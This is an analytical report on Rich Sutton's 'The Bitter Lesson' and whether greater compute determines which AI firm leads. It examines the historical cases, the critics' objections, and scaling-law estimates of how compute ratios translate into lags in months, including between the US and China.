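# What the bitter lesson implies about which AI firms lead

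## What the bitter lesson says

*The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton, argues that artificial intelligence methods which exploit large amounts of computation keep beating methods which rely on what people know about a subject. Many readers have since drawn a conclusion about companies from it. *Rich Sutton’s bitter lesson of AI* (2025), a blog post on the essay, mentions an article titled "Another Win For The Bitter Lesson" about Grok 3, a model that Elon Musk's firm xAI released in February 2025. Whether the lesson means that the firm with the most computation leads depends first on what Sutton claimed, which is narrower than the slogan.

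### Terms

Compute here means an amount of computation, which depends on how many chips a firm has, how fast they are and how long they run. (The word can also mean the equipment, as in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which uses it for chips, software and data centres together.) Compute is measured in floating point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on a computer. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP as the size of a training run for a leading model and estimates that the run uses about 83 gigawatt-hours of electricity, roughly what Estonia consumes in four days.

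An AI firm uses its compute to train finished models, to try out ideas, most of which never reach a product, and to answer users. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, which covers both experiments and training. Epoch AI also compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, and found that final training runs took only a small share of research and development spending at all three. So a firm can own a great deal of compute but put only a modest part of it into the model people judge it by.

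The frontier means the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that some definitions are based on capability and others on training compute. This report uses capability because a definition based on compute would automatically put the biggest spender at the frontier. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how a model's error falls as compute, model size or data grows.

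A general method is one that contains little knowledge of any particular subject and keeps improving as it gets more compute. Sutton's examples are search, in which a program works through possible courses of action, and learning, in which it adjusts itself to data or experience.

### The argument

Sutton's thesis is a claim about methods: over time, general methods that make use of growing compute beat methods built on human knowledge, and "by a large margin". He rests it on four observations about the history of the field, in this order:

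1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researcher finds it satisfying.
3. In the long run the approach hits a plateau and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

The lesson is bitter because the winning approach defeats the one that researchers preferred.

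Sutton says the cause is the falling price of computation, which has become exponentially cheaper for decades, a trend known as Moore's law. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) gives a version in which the computation available for a given cost doubles every 12 to 18 months. At that rate, a fixed budget buys four to eight times as much after three years and roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much after ten. Sutton complains that most researchers have worked as if the compute available to them were constant, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to make a program better.

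The assumption fails "over a slightly longer time than a typical research project", which is the only time scale Sutton gives for the arrival of much more compute. This affects how far the lesson applies, because he grants that built-in knowledge works better in the short term. Someone who needs the best possible program by next spring may be right to use built-in knowledge.

Sutton thinks knowledge and computation are compatible in principle but compete in practice, because time spent on one is taken from the other and people become committed to their approach. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make it harder to scale up later.

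### The four cases

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching deeply through possible moves on special hardware. Sutton recalls that this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been working on programs that used human understanding of the game's structure. They objected that "brute force" was not a general strategy and that people did not play that way.

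Deep Blue is a less pure example than he makes it. In slides for Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, Deep Blue's designers said its 480 chess chips examined an average of 200 million positions per second. They also said they aimed to put every evaluation term from the chess books on the chip. An evaluation term is a rule that scores one feature of a position, such as the safety of the king. Human knowledge of this sort stayed in the best programs for another two decades. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) lists the handcrafted scores that the leading program, Stockfish, still added up to judge a position in 2016, including scores for trapped pieces, pawn structure and bishop pairs.

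Their own program, AlphaZero, had none of this. It began with random moves and the rules of chess, played against itself, and trained a neural network to suggest moves and predict results. About 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated the games, and 64 newer ones trained the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, and in a 100-game match it won 28 games and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so the heavy computation had moved from playing to training. Stockfish's developers removed the last of its handcrafted evaluation in 2024 and now rely on neural networks. People still choose some of the features that the network receives, including new ones for pairs of pawns listed in the release notes for Stockfish 19.

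AlphaZero also shows that "general" here describes the learning method rather than the trained network. The same method learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but each trained network plays only its own game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

Computer Go followed the same pattern as computer chess, but took about 20 years longer. A Go player has roughly 200 possible moves each turn, compared with 37 in chess, and nobody could write a scoring rule that judged positions better than a beginner. Researchers therefore tried to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, the strongest programs of this kind ranked at 6 kyu, an intermediate amateur level.

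Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, avoided the scoring problem. A program using this method plays out many partly random games from the current position, counts how often each move leads to a win, and runs more of its later simulations on the promising branches. Within a few years, one such program, Zen, was in the top 5% of ranked human players on a large Go server. Another, MoGo, still relied on expert knowledge. It drew its random moves from a small set that expert patterns recommended, and it got its best results by combining learning with handcrafted knowledge.

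AlphaGo, the program from Google's AI company DeepMind that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from the moves of human experts. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself. After 36 hours of training it surpassed the version that had beaten Lee, and after 72 hours it defeated that version by 100 games to none. They also trained a second network of the same design on human expert games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting expert moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within a day. The comparison is close to a controlled test of Sutton's view that programs built on human knowledge do better at first but lose later.

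**Speech recognition.** In 1971 a study group under the AI pioneer Allen Newell recommended that speech recognition systems use many more sources of knowledge. It listed six levels of knowledge, from acoustics up to meaning. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded several systems to test the idea. One of them, Hearsay, consisted of cooperating modules, each specialized in a different area.

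The rival approach used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of hidden states, such as the sounds a speaker intends. The computer observes only the noisy acoustic result. An algorithm estimates from recordings how likely each state is to follow another and to produce a given sound. One of the first such systems was Dragon, which the Computer History Museum's *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* dates to 1974. The models worked well enough as an approximation to dominate the field, although linguists knew that no human language works this way and AI experts doubted that such a simple model could represent higher-level knowledge. Huang and colleagues add, as Sutton does not, that Newell's levels survived because designers could model each one as a hidden Markov process nested inside the next. The big change was that statistics replaced hand-written rules where possible. Deep neural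 networks later went further by learning which features of the sound to use.

Early computer vision researchers looked for edges or for simple solids called generalized cylinders, or used SIFT features, which are hand-designed descriptions of small patches of an image. This changed in the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) calls 2012 the turning point. That year's winner, now known as AlexNet, was a neural network with 60 million adjustable numbers that learned directly from the colour values of the pixels. The runner-up still used statistical summaries of local image features.

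*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error rates, counting an answer as wrong if the right label is not among the program's five guesses. The rate fell from 28.2% in 2010, before deep learning, to 16.4% for AlexNet and 2.25% in 2017. A trained person's error rate is about 5%. All entrants had the same 1.2 million training images, so better data does not explain AlexNet's win. Sutton acknowledges that some human knowledge remained here too. Modern networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter all over the image, so they process a cat in the left corner the same way as one in the right.

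### Why search and learning

Search and learning improve with more computing power, because a program can always examine more positions or train on more games without waiting for a person to have another idea. Sutton singles them out as the two methods that seem to scale without limit. A faster machine might apply a handwritten chess rule about king safety a thousand times faster, but the rule itself would be no better. AlphaGo Zero combined search and learning in a loop. Search found better moves than the network alone would have chosen, the network trained on those moves, and the improved network made the next search stronger.

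He has a second reason, which concerns the world more than the price of chips. Space, objects and other agents are endlessly complex, he argues, so any simple account of them that researchers build in will fall short. They should build in only the methods for discovering such things. (Language models, which learn from human writing, are an awkward fit, and in 2025 Sutton himself questioned whether they are a case of his lesson.)

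More compute does not help every search or learning program equally, though. MoGo ran on 800 processor cores, but simulations that run at the same time cannot use each other's results. So for the same number of simulations, a parallel search usually plays worse than a sequential one.

Sutton writes that speech researchers' reliance on their own knowledge proved a waste of time when massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". Only the first of these two conditions follows from Moore's law. Go is the clearest example. Computers grew faster throughout the three decades in which conventional search failed at the game, and progress came when researchers found a different kind of search. Design also mattered within AlphaGo Zero. With the training games held fixed, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging two networks into one added roughly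 another 600. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. Sutton does not discuss how hard such methods are to find, or who finds them.

### A lesson for researchers

The essay is advice to people deciding what to work on. The writer Michael Nielsen likewise reads it as a warning about how tempting it is to build expert knowledge into a system. Sutton names no firm and never mentions competition between firms. His closest example is DARPA's speech recognition contest of the 1970s, where he focuses on which type of method won.

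*Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) describes a broader reading of the essay that has become popular, "Scale Is All You Need", and leaves open whether Sutton or his readers are to blame for it. The paper itself holds that scale is necessary but not sufficient, which fits the essay better than the slogan does. Applying Sutton's claim about methods to firms also requires further premises. The cause he names, the falling price of computation, lets all buyers afford more of it, so it cannot by itself explain why one firm would be ahead of another.

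## The argument that the biggest buyer of compute leads

People who infer from the bitter lesson that the richest AI firm will lead may have any of three claims in mind. The first, which is Sutton's own, is that general methods win in the long run. The second is that, at a given date, the firm with more compute has the better model. The third, which goes furthest, is that a firm can take the lead just by outspending its rivals on compute.

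The firms with the most chips could have the best models even if buying more chips does not put a firm in the lead. Suppose a firm with a better model attracts more customers and investors, and spends their money on chips. The same firms would then have the best models and the most chips, but a newcomer that bought as many chips would not get an equally good model as a result.

### Five premises

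Written out, the argument for the claim about buying looks like this:

1. General methods beat methods built on human knowledge.
2. They win through the compute applied to them.
3. Rival firms have equally good methods.
4. A firm with enough money can buy compute and put it to use.
5. The resulting advantage is large enough to decide the order of the firms.

Therefore the firm that spends the most on compute leads. Without premise 4, the argument supports only the claim about firms, because how a firm got its compute no longer matters.

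Sutton supplies premises 1 and 2. His readers have added the other three, usually without stating them. The premise that rivals have equally good methods is the easiest to miss. The blog post *Rich Sutton's bitter lesson of AI* restates the lesson with the condition "all else being equal" and warns that all else is often not equal. In a comparison of firms, "all else" includes their methods.

The premise has some support. A general method contains little knowledge of any particular subject, so a rival has less to copy, and researchers have published many of the important general methods. But Sutton's essay gives no reason to think that all firms find these methods at the same time or run them equally well.

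### Why a falling price does not rank firms

Cheaper computation does not change how much compute one firm has relative to another at a single date. A firm's compute is its spending divided by the price, so a firm that spends $10 billion has ten times as much compute as one that spends $1 billion, whatever the price is. The falling price can therefore help explain why the models of 2026 are better than those of 2016, but to explain why one firm's 2026 model is better than another's, we need something that differs between the firms, such as their spending, data, methods or skill.

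Cheaper compute can make a lead harder to keep. If the compute available per dollar doubles every 12 to 18 months, a firm with a constant budget can buy ten times as much compute after 3.3 to 5 years. It can then afford a training run that initially required a rival with ten times its budget. If the rival has kept spending, it will have moved on to larger runs by then. Moore's law alone therefore does not preserve the rival's lead, which depends on continuing to outspend others.

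Sutton's historical cases compare different kinds of method, so they do not show whether the biggest buyer of compute leads. A test of that claim would hold the method fixed and vary the compute.

### Three invented cases

Two firms could own the same number of identical chips, devote the same share of them to training, and still produce models of clearly different quality. The claim that the firm with the most compute leads cannot explain this difference, since neither firm has more. The bitter lesson's claim about methods could explain it if one firm relied on handwritten rules, but not if both train large neural networks. In that case the difference must have another source, perhaps better data or fewer mistakes during training. This does not refute the claim about firms, which only covers firms with unequal compute, but these other factors would presumably still matter if one firm bought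 20% more chips.

A firm with ten times its rival's compute can still fall behind if its method stops improving. Suppose its model scores 60 on some test and would still score 60 with any amount of additional compute. The smaller firm's model scores 50 but gains five points each time its compute doubles, so after three doublings it leads with 65. At the rate above, falling prices alone would give the smaller firm those doublings in three to four and a half years. The larger firm's compute would also double three times, but its score would stay at 60.

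Sutton's lesson favours the smaller firm in the long run if the larger firm's method has stopped improving with more compute and the smaller firm's has not. The larger firm can recover by changing its method, but then its spending no longer decides which firm leads.

In the last case a small firm has the better method, and both methods keep improving. Two terms help here. The efficiency multiplier is how many times less compute a better method needs to reach the same result as an older one. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency multiplier of the method that uses it. Suppose the large firm has 10 units of compute and the older method, with a multiplier of 1, while the small firm has 1 unit:

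| Small firm's multiplier | Large firm's effective compute | Small firm's effective compute | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 4 | Large firm |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | Neither |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | Small firm |

The small firm leads only if its method multiplies its effective compute by more than the ratio of the large firm's compute to its own. The lead lasts only as long as the large firm lacks the method. Suppose the large firm has 10 units of compute, the small firm has 1, and the method has a multiplier of 20. Once the large firm learns the method, it has 200 units of effective compute to the small firm's 20, and the original ratio of ten to one returns.

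This suggests replacing the premise that rivals' methods are equal with a weaker, more plausible one, that their methods differ by less than their compute does. Whether that is true has to be checked for particular firms. The size of the advantage also has to be checked, since ten times the effective compute does not necessarily make a model ten times as good in any way users would notice.

### The strong version in its defenders' words

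In *Grok 3*, a February 2025 article in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Alberto Romero argued that the biggest buyer of compute leads. xAI had trained the Grok 3 model on Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. By Romero's account, the model was roughly level with the best from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and ahead of them on some tests. He contrasted xAI with the Chinese firm DeepSeek, which had about 50,000 chips by his figures and had optimised its software at every level to compensate for having fewer. He concluded that "scaling wins over raw cleverness every time".

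Romero argues that money reliably buys computing power, at least for now, whereas a good algorithmic trick takes rare insight and may fail at a larger scale. He concludes that a firm that can pursue either is "almost always better off" enlarging its computer. This advice is about how one firm should spend its next dollar, and it can be right even if a rival with better methods stays ahead. Romero also says that the bitter lesson is an observation, not a law of nature, that it leaves room for better algorithms, and that xAI had an outstanding team.

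The comparison of xAI with DeepSeek is weak evidence. Romero did not know whether xAI had changed its model's design or how much it had optimised, and he inferred that it had "probably" just used more compute. He also assumed that a firm with twice as many chips trains with about twice as many. When a reader of The Algorithmic Bridge disputed the figure of 50,000 chips for DeepSeek, Romero agreed that it was very inaccurate. If DeepSeek had far fewer chips, xAI needed an even larger advantage in compute to get the same result.

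In other replies to readers, Romero conceded that performance does not rise linearly with compute. He wrote that the reason Grok 3 was not better was that xAI was barely two years old, and he expected xAI to gain a lot by adopting the tricks that DeepSeek had published. If so, DeepSeek's methods were better than xAI's for a given amount of compute. Romero also says that DeepSeek would have had much better results with a cluster the size of xAI's. That is plausible, but it supports only the premise that a given method does better with more compute. With equal clusters, DeepSeek might have come out ahead of xAI.

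Romero gave another reason why both latecomers caught up, largely unrelated to Colossus. Until about 2024, firms improved their models mainly through pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. This favoured OpenAI, which had spent years gathering data and chips. Firms then turned their attention to post-training, the later stage that, among other things, teaches a model to reason through problems. Gains there were still cheap, so newcomers could catch up quickly. Romero expected post-training to become expensive too, leaving only firms with enough money and compute able to compete. Even so, he did not predict that xAI would be ahead a year later. He thought the three older firms still had a small head start and that the race had no clear winner.

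The article also casts doubt on the premise that money can buy compute, since factors other than budget affected how much two firms could get. US export controls restricted DeepSeek's access to chips, and its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had called the controls his main obstacle to building better models, Romero reports. Meanwhile, xAI was getting priority access to Nvidia's next chips, which Romero put down to favouritism.

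In *Bitter Economics*, Martin Casado (2025), an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that extra money and staff soon stop helping in traditional software because large projects become too complex to coordinate. Investors often see too much funding harm a startup. He argues that AI is different because training can spread across many chips at once, so a fairly small team can turn a great deal of money into a more powerful system. In his words, hard technical problems become "simply a matter of economics", and "compute overrides cleverness" on the winning path.

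This is a good argument for the premise that firms can buy compute and put it to use. It gives little reason to expect any particular firm to lead, because Casado compares AI with older software and never compares one AI firm with another. If capital steadily produces better models, it does so for every firm that can raise it. Casado also limits the argument himself, saying that electric power has become a tighter constraint than chips, that the capital goes to "talented teams", and that the arrangement lasts only until the next "wall of complexity". He has an interest in the conclusion, since his firm's business is supplying capital.

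On one account, OpenAI's early history is evidence against the strong version, though it can look like evidence for it. Nielsen quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who describes OpenAI as betting on what he calls the scaling hypothesis, that simple learning algorithms run on large, simple networks would become highly capable and so attract funding for still more compute. OpenAI set up a for-profit company partly because it needed that money. At the time, DeepMind had long-term funding from Google and a far larger staff. So in Branwen's telling, the poorer firm staked everything on scale, making a judgement about methods first and raising the money for compute afterwards.

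### Objections to the claim about methods

This argument assumes that general methods win. Several researchers disputed that within weeks of Sutton's essay, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks did so within a week, in *A Better Lesson*. Brooks pointed out that people still design the networks. His main example was convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in an image. He wrote that a network that had to learn this for itself would need many orders of magnitude more computation. For most problems, people must also choose the network's structure and the way it trains. In his view, human ingenuity had moved into this design work, and Sutton no longer counted it.

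Shimon Whiteson, a computer scientist at Oxford, made a related objection on Twitter. He argued that although researchers had abandoned many attempts to build in human knowledge, those they kept, such as convolution, matter as much to modern AI as computation does. He also drew the opposite conclusion from Sutton's point about complexity, arguing that because the world is so complex, search and learning will fail unless they start with the right assumptions.

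Later work on images partly answers this. Vision transformers are networks that can relate any patch of an image to any other, without convolution's built-in preference for nearby pixels. *Bias is the Absence of Data* recounts that convolutional networks did better when data was limited, but vision transformers overtook them once they had much more of it. Brooks was right that learning such things from scratch takes a lot of resources, but researchers eventually found it worth it.

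*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a more direct test on Atari video games. (An inductive bias is an assumption that steers a program towards some solutions over others.) The researchers replaced rules of thumb that people had tuned for these games with solutions the program learned. The learned versions were competitive even on Atari and seemed to carry over better to unfamiliar tasks. Clipping, a rule of thumb that limits the size of the rewards a program receives, still helped on several games. The experiment does not settle Whiteson's objection because it concerned rules of thumb for particular games, whereas his best example is the design of the network.

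Sutton could reply that he did want researchers to build in methods of discovery. But someone has to invent those methods, and *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) notes that choosing a network design or training method for a given dataset is still largely trial and error. If success still takes ingenuity, one firm can have more of it than another, so Brooks and Whiteson weaken the premise that rivals have equally good methods more than they weaken the claim about methods.

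Brooks also described a network for self-driving cars that classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know stop signs are red. The network had trained on tens of millions of images without learning how a pixel's colour relates to an object's real colour. Larger training sets might fix this, but Brooks thought people who collect and label them build in knowledge just as much as people who write rules.

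Data is easier to add to than a set of handwritten rules. A developer can give a learning program another million images without redesigning it, whereas each new rule has to fit in with the old ones. But *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* warns that as a dataset grows, new examples eventually stop making it more varied, so developers cannot rely on more data indefinitely. Brooks's point also applies in a new form to language models, because they rely on human writing. Rogers (2026) calls this reliance the "human knowledge loophole" in the lesson. The loophole matters to the claim about firms if one firm has human-made data that its rivals cannot get, because more chips would not make up for the rivals' lack of it.

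Max Welling, a machine learning researcher who published his response in April 2019, is more concerned with cases where data is scarce. *Max Welling*, a 2021 episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk, summarises his position: no program can make predictions without assumptions, and when there is too little data, people have to supply more of those assumptions from what they know. A flexible model can fit many patterns, so with few examples it easily fits coincidences in the data. Expert knowledge rules out some of those patterns in advance.

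A simulation in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) supports Welling's point but also shows its limits. It compares an expert's model, which leaves out some of the relevant factors, with flexible models that can learn all of them. The expert's model is better when data is scarce, but a flexible model overtakes it as the data grows, provided it is regularised (discouraged from fitting noise). Regularisation cut the data needed to reach a given level of performance from 1,500 observations to 175. But flexible models also need vastly more computation. Sutton's general methods therefore work best where both data and compute are plentiful, and a firm with spare chips but too little data may not benefit from them.

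Physics is the hardest area for Sutton's argument because some of the knowledge built into models there is true. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether to build more physics into models of how atoms interact or to train larger models on more data. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning until researchers build in the relevant symmetries. DeepMind's Danilo Rezende agreed, and suggested that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. That distinction is sensible, and it leaves the lesson mostly intact for language, where linguists' rules never came close to capturing what speakers do.

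Brooks also disputed Sutton's explanation for the bitter lesson, which was that computation keeps getting cheaper. Moore's law was slowing down, he wrote, and some chip designers were reporting that the time it took for a single chip's computation to double was going from one year to twenty. Chips were also using more power as they improved. The computers in self-driving cars needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. Specialised chips would help, but they would tie the hardware to one type of network and require even more human design.

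Nielsen accepts that Moore's law is fading and that the bitter lesson gradually loses force as it does. But he guesses that computation per dollar could still improve by a factor of a million or more over the next few decades, through better specialised chips and circuits stacked in three dimensions. He also expected organisations that were paying a few thousand dollars to train a network to start paying many millions, though he notes that this is not strictly about the price of computation.

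The distinction between price and spending matters to firms. Suppose Brooks was right and the price of compute halves only once every twenty years. A firm with a fixed budget would then need about 66 years to afford ten times as much compute, instead of 3.3 to 5. Sutton's reason for the claim about methods would be much weaker, but a rich firm's lead in compute would be much safer, since rivals could catch up only by raising more money. Brooks saw part of this in 2019, when he complained that only very large companies could pay for the computation that many networks needed, which he thought was not a sustainable way to make progress. But his complaint is about which companies can afford to compete, and there may be several of them.

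Nielsen's own main objection is that Sutton calls general methods "ultimately" the most effective without saying whether that means in five years or a hundred. He guesses, admitting he has no evidence, that in 1997 AlphaZero's approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue, which used roughly 8,000 features to judge a position. For a developer with that year's computers, combining search with chess knowledge was the right choice.

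Nielsen also looks beyond the tasks usually called AI. In factoring large numbers, better algorithms based on human understanding have contributed far more than Moore's law. Nobody trains a neural network to serve as an operating system. One could reply that Sutton was only talking about AI, but Nielsen thinks this avoids the problem by reserving the name "AI" for tasks at which handwritten methods do badly. His operating system example needs an update because AI models now write a good deal of conventional software, though the programs they write are still ordinary code.

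Sutton can accept the point about timing, because his claim about methods still holds if the general method wins twenty years later. But the claim about firms concerns who is ahead at a given date, and a firm that backs the right method before there is enough compute to run it can lose to a rival with a well-made hybrid.

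## How large a lead extra compute buys

Scaling laws give an estimate of how much a model's error falls with extra compute, which can then be converted into a lead in months.

### The scaling law

The usual formula is:

L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

- L is the model's error. For language models, researchers normally use the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word or part of a word.
- C is training compute in FLOP.
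- L₀ is the floor, the error that would remain with unlimited compute. Even a perfect model could not know exactly how a stranger's sentence will end.
- A is a constant that sets the size of the error above the floor.
- α (alpha) sets how fast the error above the floor falls as compute grows.

The error above the floor, A × C^(−α), is the reducible error. If α is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about 11%, because 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. Another tenfold increase cuts what remains by another 11%. To halve the reducible error, a firm would need 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

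Estimates of α vary a lot. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) mainly uses 0.155, from research on DeepMind's Chinchilla model, but also uses 0.057, from an older study. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 30% with the first value and by 12% with the second.

With their numbers filled in, the formula is L = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155). A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP then gives a loss of 1.784, and a run ten times as large gives 1.759. Almost all of the loss is floor by this point, so the bigger spender's total loss is only 1.4% lower. (Both runs are far larger than the ones behind the formula, so these figures are rough.)

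Bengio and colleagues report that scaling laws have held as model size grew about a millionfold, but warn that the laws may break down beyond the observed range. Scaling laws also predict technical measures rather than value to users. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved about as much as scaling laws predicted.

### Effective compute

To compare firms with different methods, we can replace C in the formula with effective compute. A firm with a third of its rival's compute and a method three times as efficient then has the same error as its rival. (This treats the efficiency multiplier as the same at every scale, which is wrong for methods that change α itself.)

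Studies of language models suggest that efficiency improves about threefold each year, according to Bengio and colleagues, though the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. To be three times as efficient as its rival, the smaller firm therefore needs methods about a year ahead. It would need to be 19 months ahead if efficiency doubled each year, and about seven months ahead if efficiency improved sixfold.

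### Turning a ratio into months

Suppose a leader has R times as much compute as a follower, and both multiply their compute by g every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level after T years, when g^T = R. Taking natural logarithms gives:

T = ln R / ln g

If the leader has ten times a rival's compute and compute grows fivefold each year, the rival's lag T is ln 10 / ln 5 = 2.30 / 1.61 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and the lag falls to about 10 months.

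α does not appear in this calculation. The lag is the same whether ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 11% or by 30%, which is convenient given how much estimates of α differ. But the lag therefore gives no idea of how much better the leader's model is.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models grows fivefold a year. Elsewhere Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. Bengio and colleagues say that existing growth rates imply 10,000 times more training compute in 2030 than GPT-4 used in 2023, which works out at about fourfold a year. The table uses fivefold growth and shows how the lag depends on efficiency.

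| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Efficiency constant | Efficiency ×2 per year | Efficiency ×3 per year | Efficiency ×6 per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5.2 months | 3.6 months | 3.1 months | 2.4 months |
| 3.5 times | 9.3 months | 6.5 months | 5.6 months | 4.4 months |
| 7 times | 14.5 months | 10.1 months | 8.6 months | 6.9 months |
| 10 times | 17.2 months | 12.0 months | 10.2 months | 8.1 months |

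A firm's lead grows with the logarithm of the ratio of its compute to its rival's, so each doubling of that ratio adds the same number of months. If efficiency triples each year, a firm with twice its rival's compute is about 7.6 months ahead. A firm with four times as much is about 15 months ahead, and one with eight times as much is about 23 months ahead.

If scaling slows, a given compute ratio will amount to a longer lead. Epoch AI finds that longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It argues that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and it expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole, and Epoch AI notes that once they have a much larger share of the total, their growth will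 depend more on how many chips the industry makes. The combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold per year. If frontier training compute slowed to that rate and efficiency still tripled each year, a sevenfold compute ratio would amount to a lead of nearly 12 months instead of 8.6.

### The gap between the United States and China

In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang estimated in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the US has about seven times as much compute as China and that its leading labs are six to nine months ahead. The article doesn't derive either figure from the other. If efficiency triples each year, the formula gives a lead of 8.6 months for a sevenfold compute ratio, which is within his range.

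This supports the formula less than it seems to, because individual labs, rather than countries, train models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) attributes China's competitive models partly to export controls having less effect on a single training run than on a whole ecosystem. A country with few chips can still put enough of them into one project. AI Futures Project (*Why America Wins*) makes the same point. Its older figures gave OpenAI 5–10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%, so OpenAI had roughly five to ten times as much. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the national ratio at nine to one, but the ratio between a leading US lab and a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one.

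If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lab that is six months ahead has 3.9 times the follower's effective compute, and a lab that is nine months ahead has 7.6 times. If the US lab has ten times as much physical compute, the Chinese lab must be getting 1.3 to 2.6 times as much out of each chip-hour. If the US lab has only 3.5 times as much, the Chinese lab is getting 0.5 to 0.9 times as much. A lag of six to nine months could therefore mean that Chinese labs are either more or less efficient than American ones, and nobody can tell which without knowing how much compute the particular labs have.

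The comparison also assumes that both labs put the same share of their compute into training their best model and that their compute grows at the same rate. Wang, however, says the gap between the countries is widening. If the growth rates differ, there are two different lags. Suppose the leader has seven times the follower's effective compute today, and the leader's grows 15-fold per year while the follower's grows only ninefold. The follower is now where the leader was 8.6 months ago, but it will need 10.6 months to reach the leader's current level.

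The formula also assumes that both labs' methods improve equally fast. More compute allows more experiments, so the leader's methods may improve faster. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, because experiments only partly substitute for time.

Copying can shrink the lead that extra compute gives. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, getting some of the benefit of the rival's compute without paying for it. Wang writes that distillation helped Chinese engineers stay close behind American labs "for a while". Parrack argues that a country that distils American models, steals their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or copies secret methods could remove much or all of the US lead overnight. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists export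 controls and a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that may leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. If distillation has been important, stopping it would lengthen the lag even if nobody's compute changed.

Any lag in months also depends on how one measures capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties that best predicted the scores. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units per year. The top ten models, which included ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four and a half months of progress at that rate. By the lag formula, 2.7 times as much effective compute would produce a lead of that size.

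A firm could be months ahead in one field and behind in another, which a single scale of overall capability doesn't show. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse.

### The case that big spenders lose their advantage

Gundlach and colleagues argue that spending buys an advantage that eventually shrinks to almost nothing. They compare a leading developer with a "meek" one whose training budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold per year and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold, so the meek developer's effective compute grows about 3.9-fold per year. The leader also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year, which brings its growth to 14-fold. After t years the difference in their losses is:

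A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

C₀ is the compute both start with. The floor cancels out and each remaining term falls towards zero, so the difference does too. The table uses the paper's assumptions, with α at 0.155. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows how far the meek developer lags behind the leader.

| Year | Leader's spending | Meek developer's reducible error | Leader's reducible error | Difference | Lag |
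|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 9.6 years |

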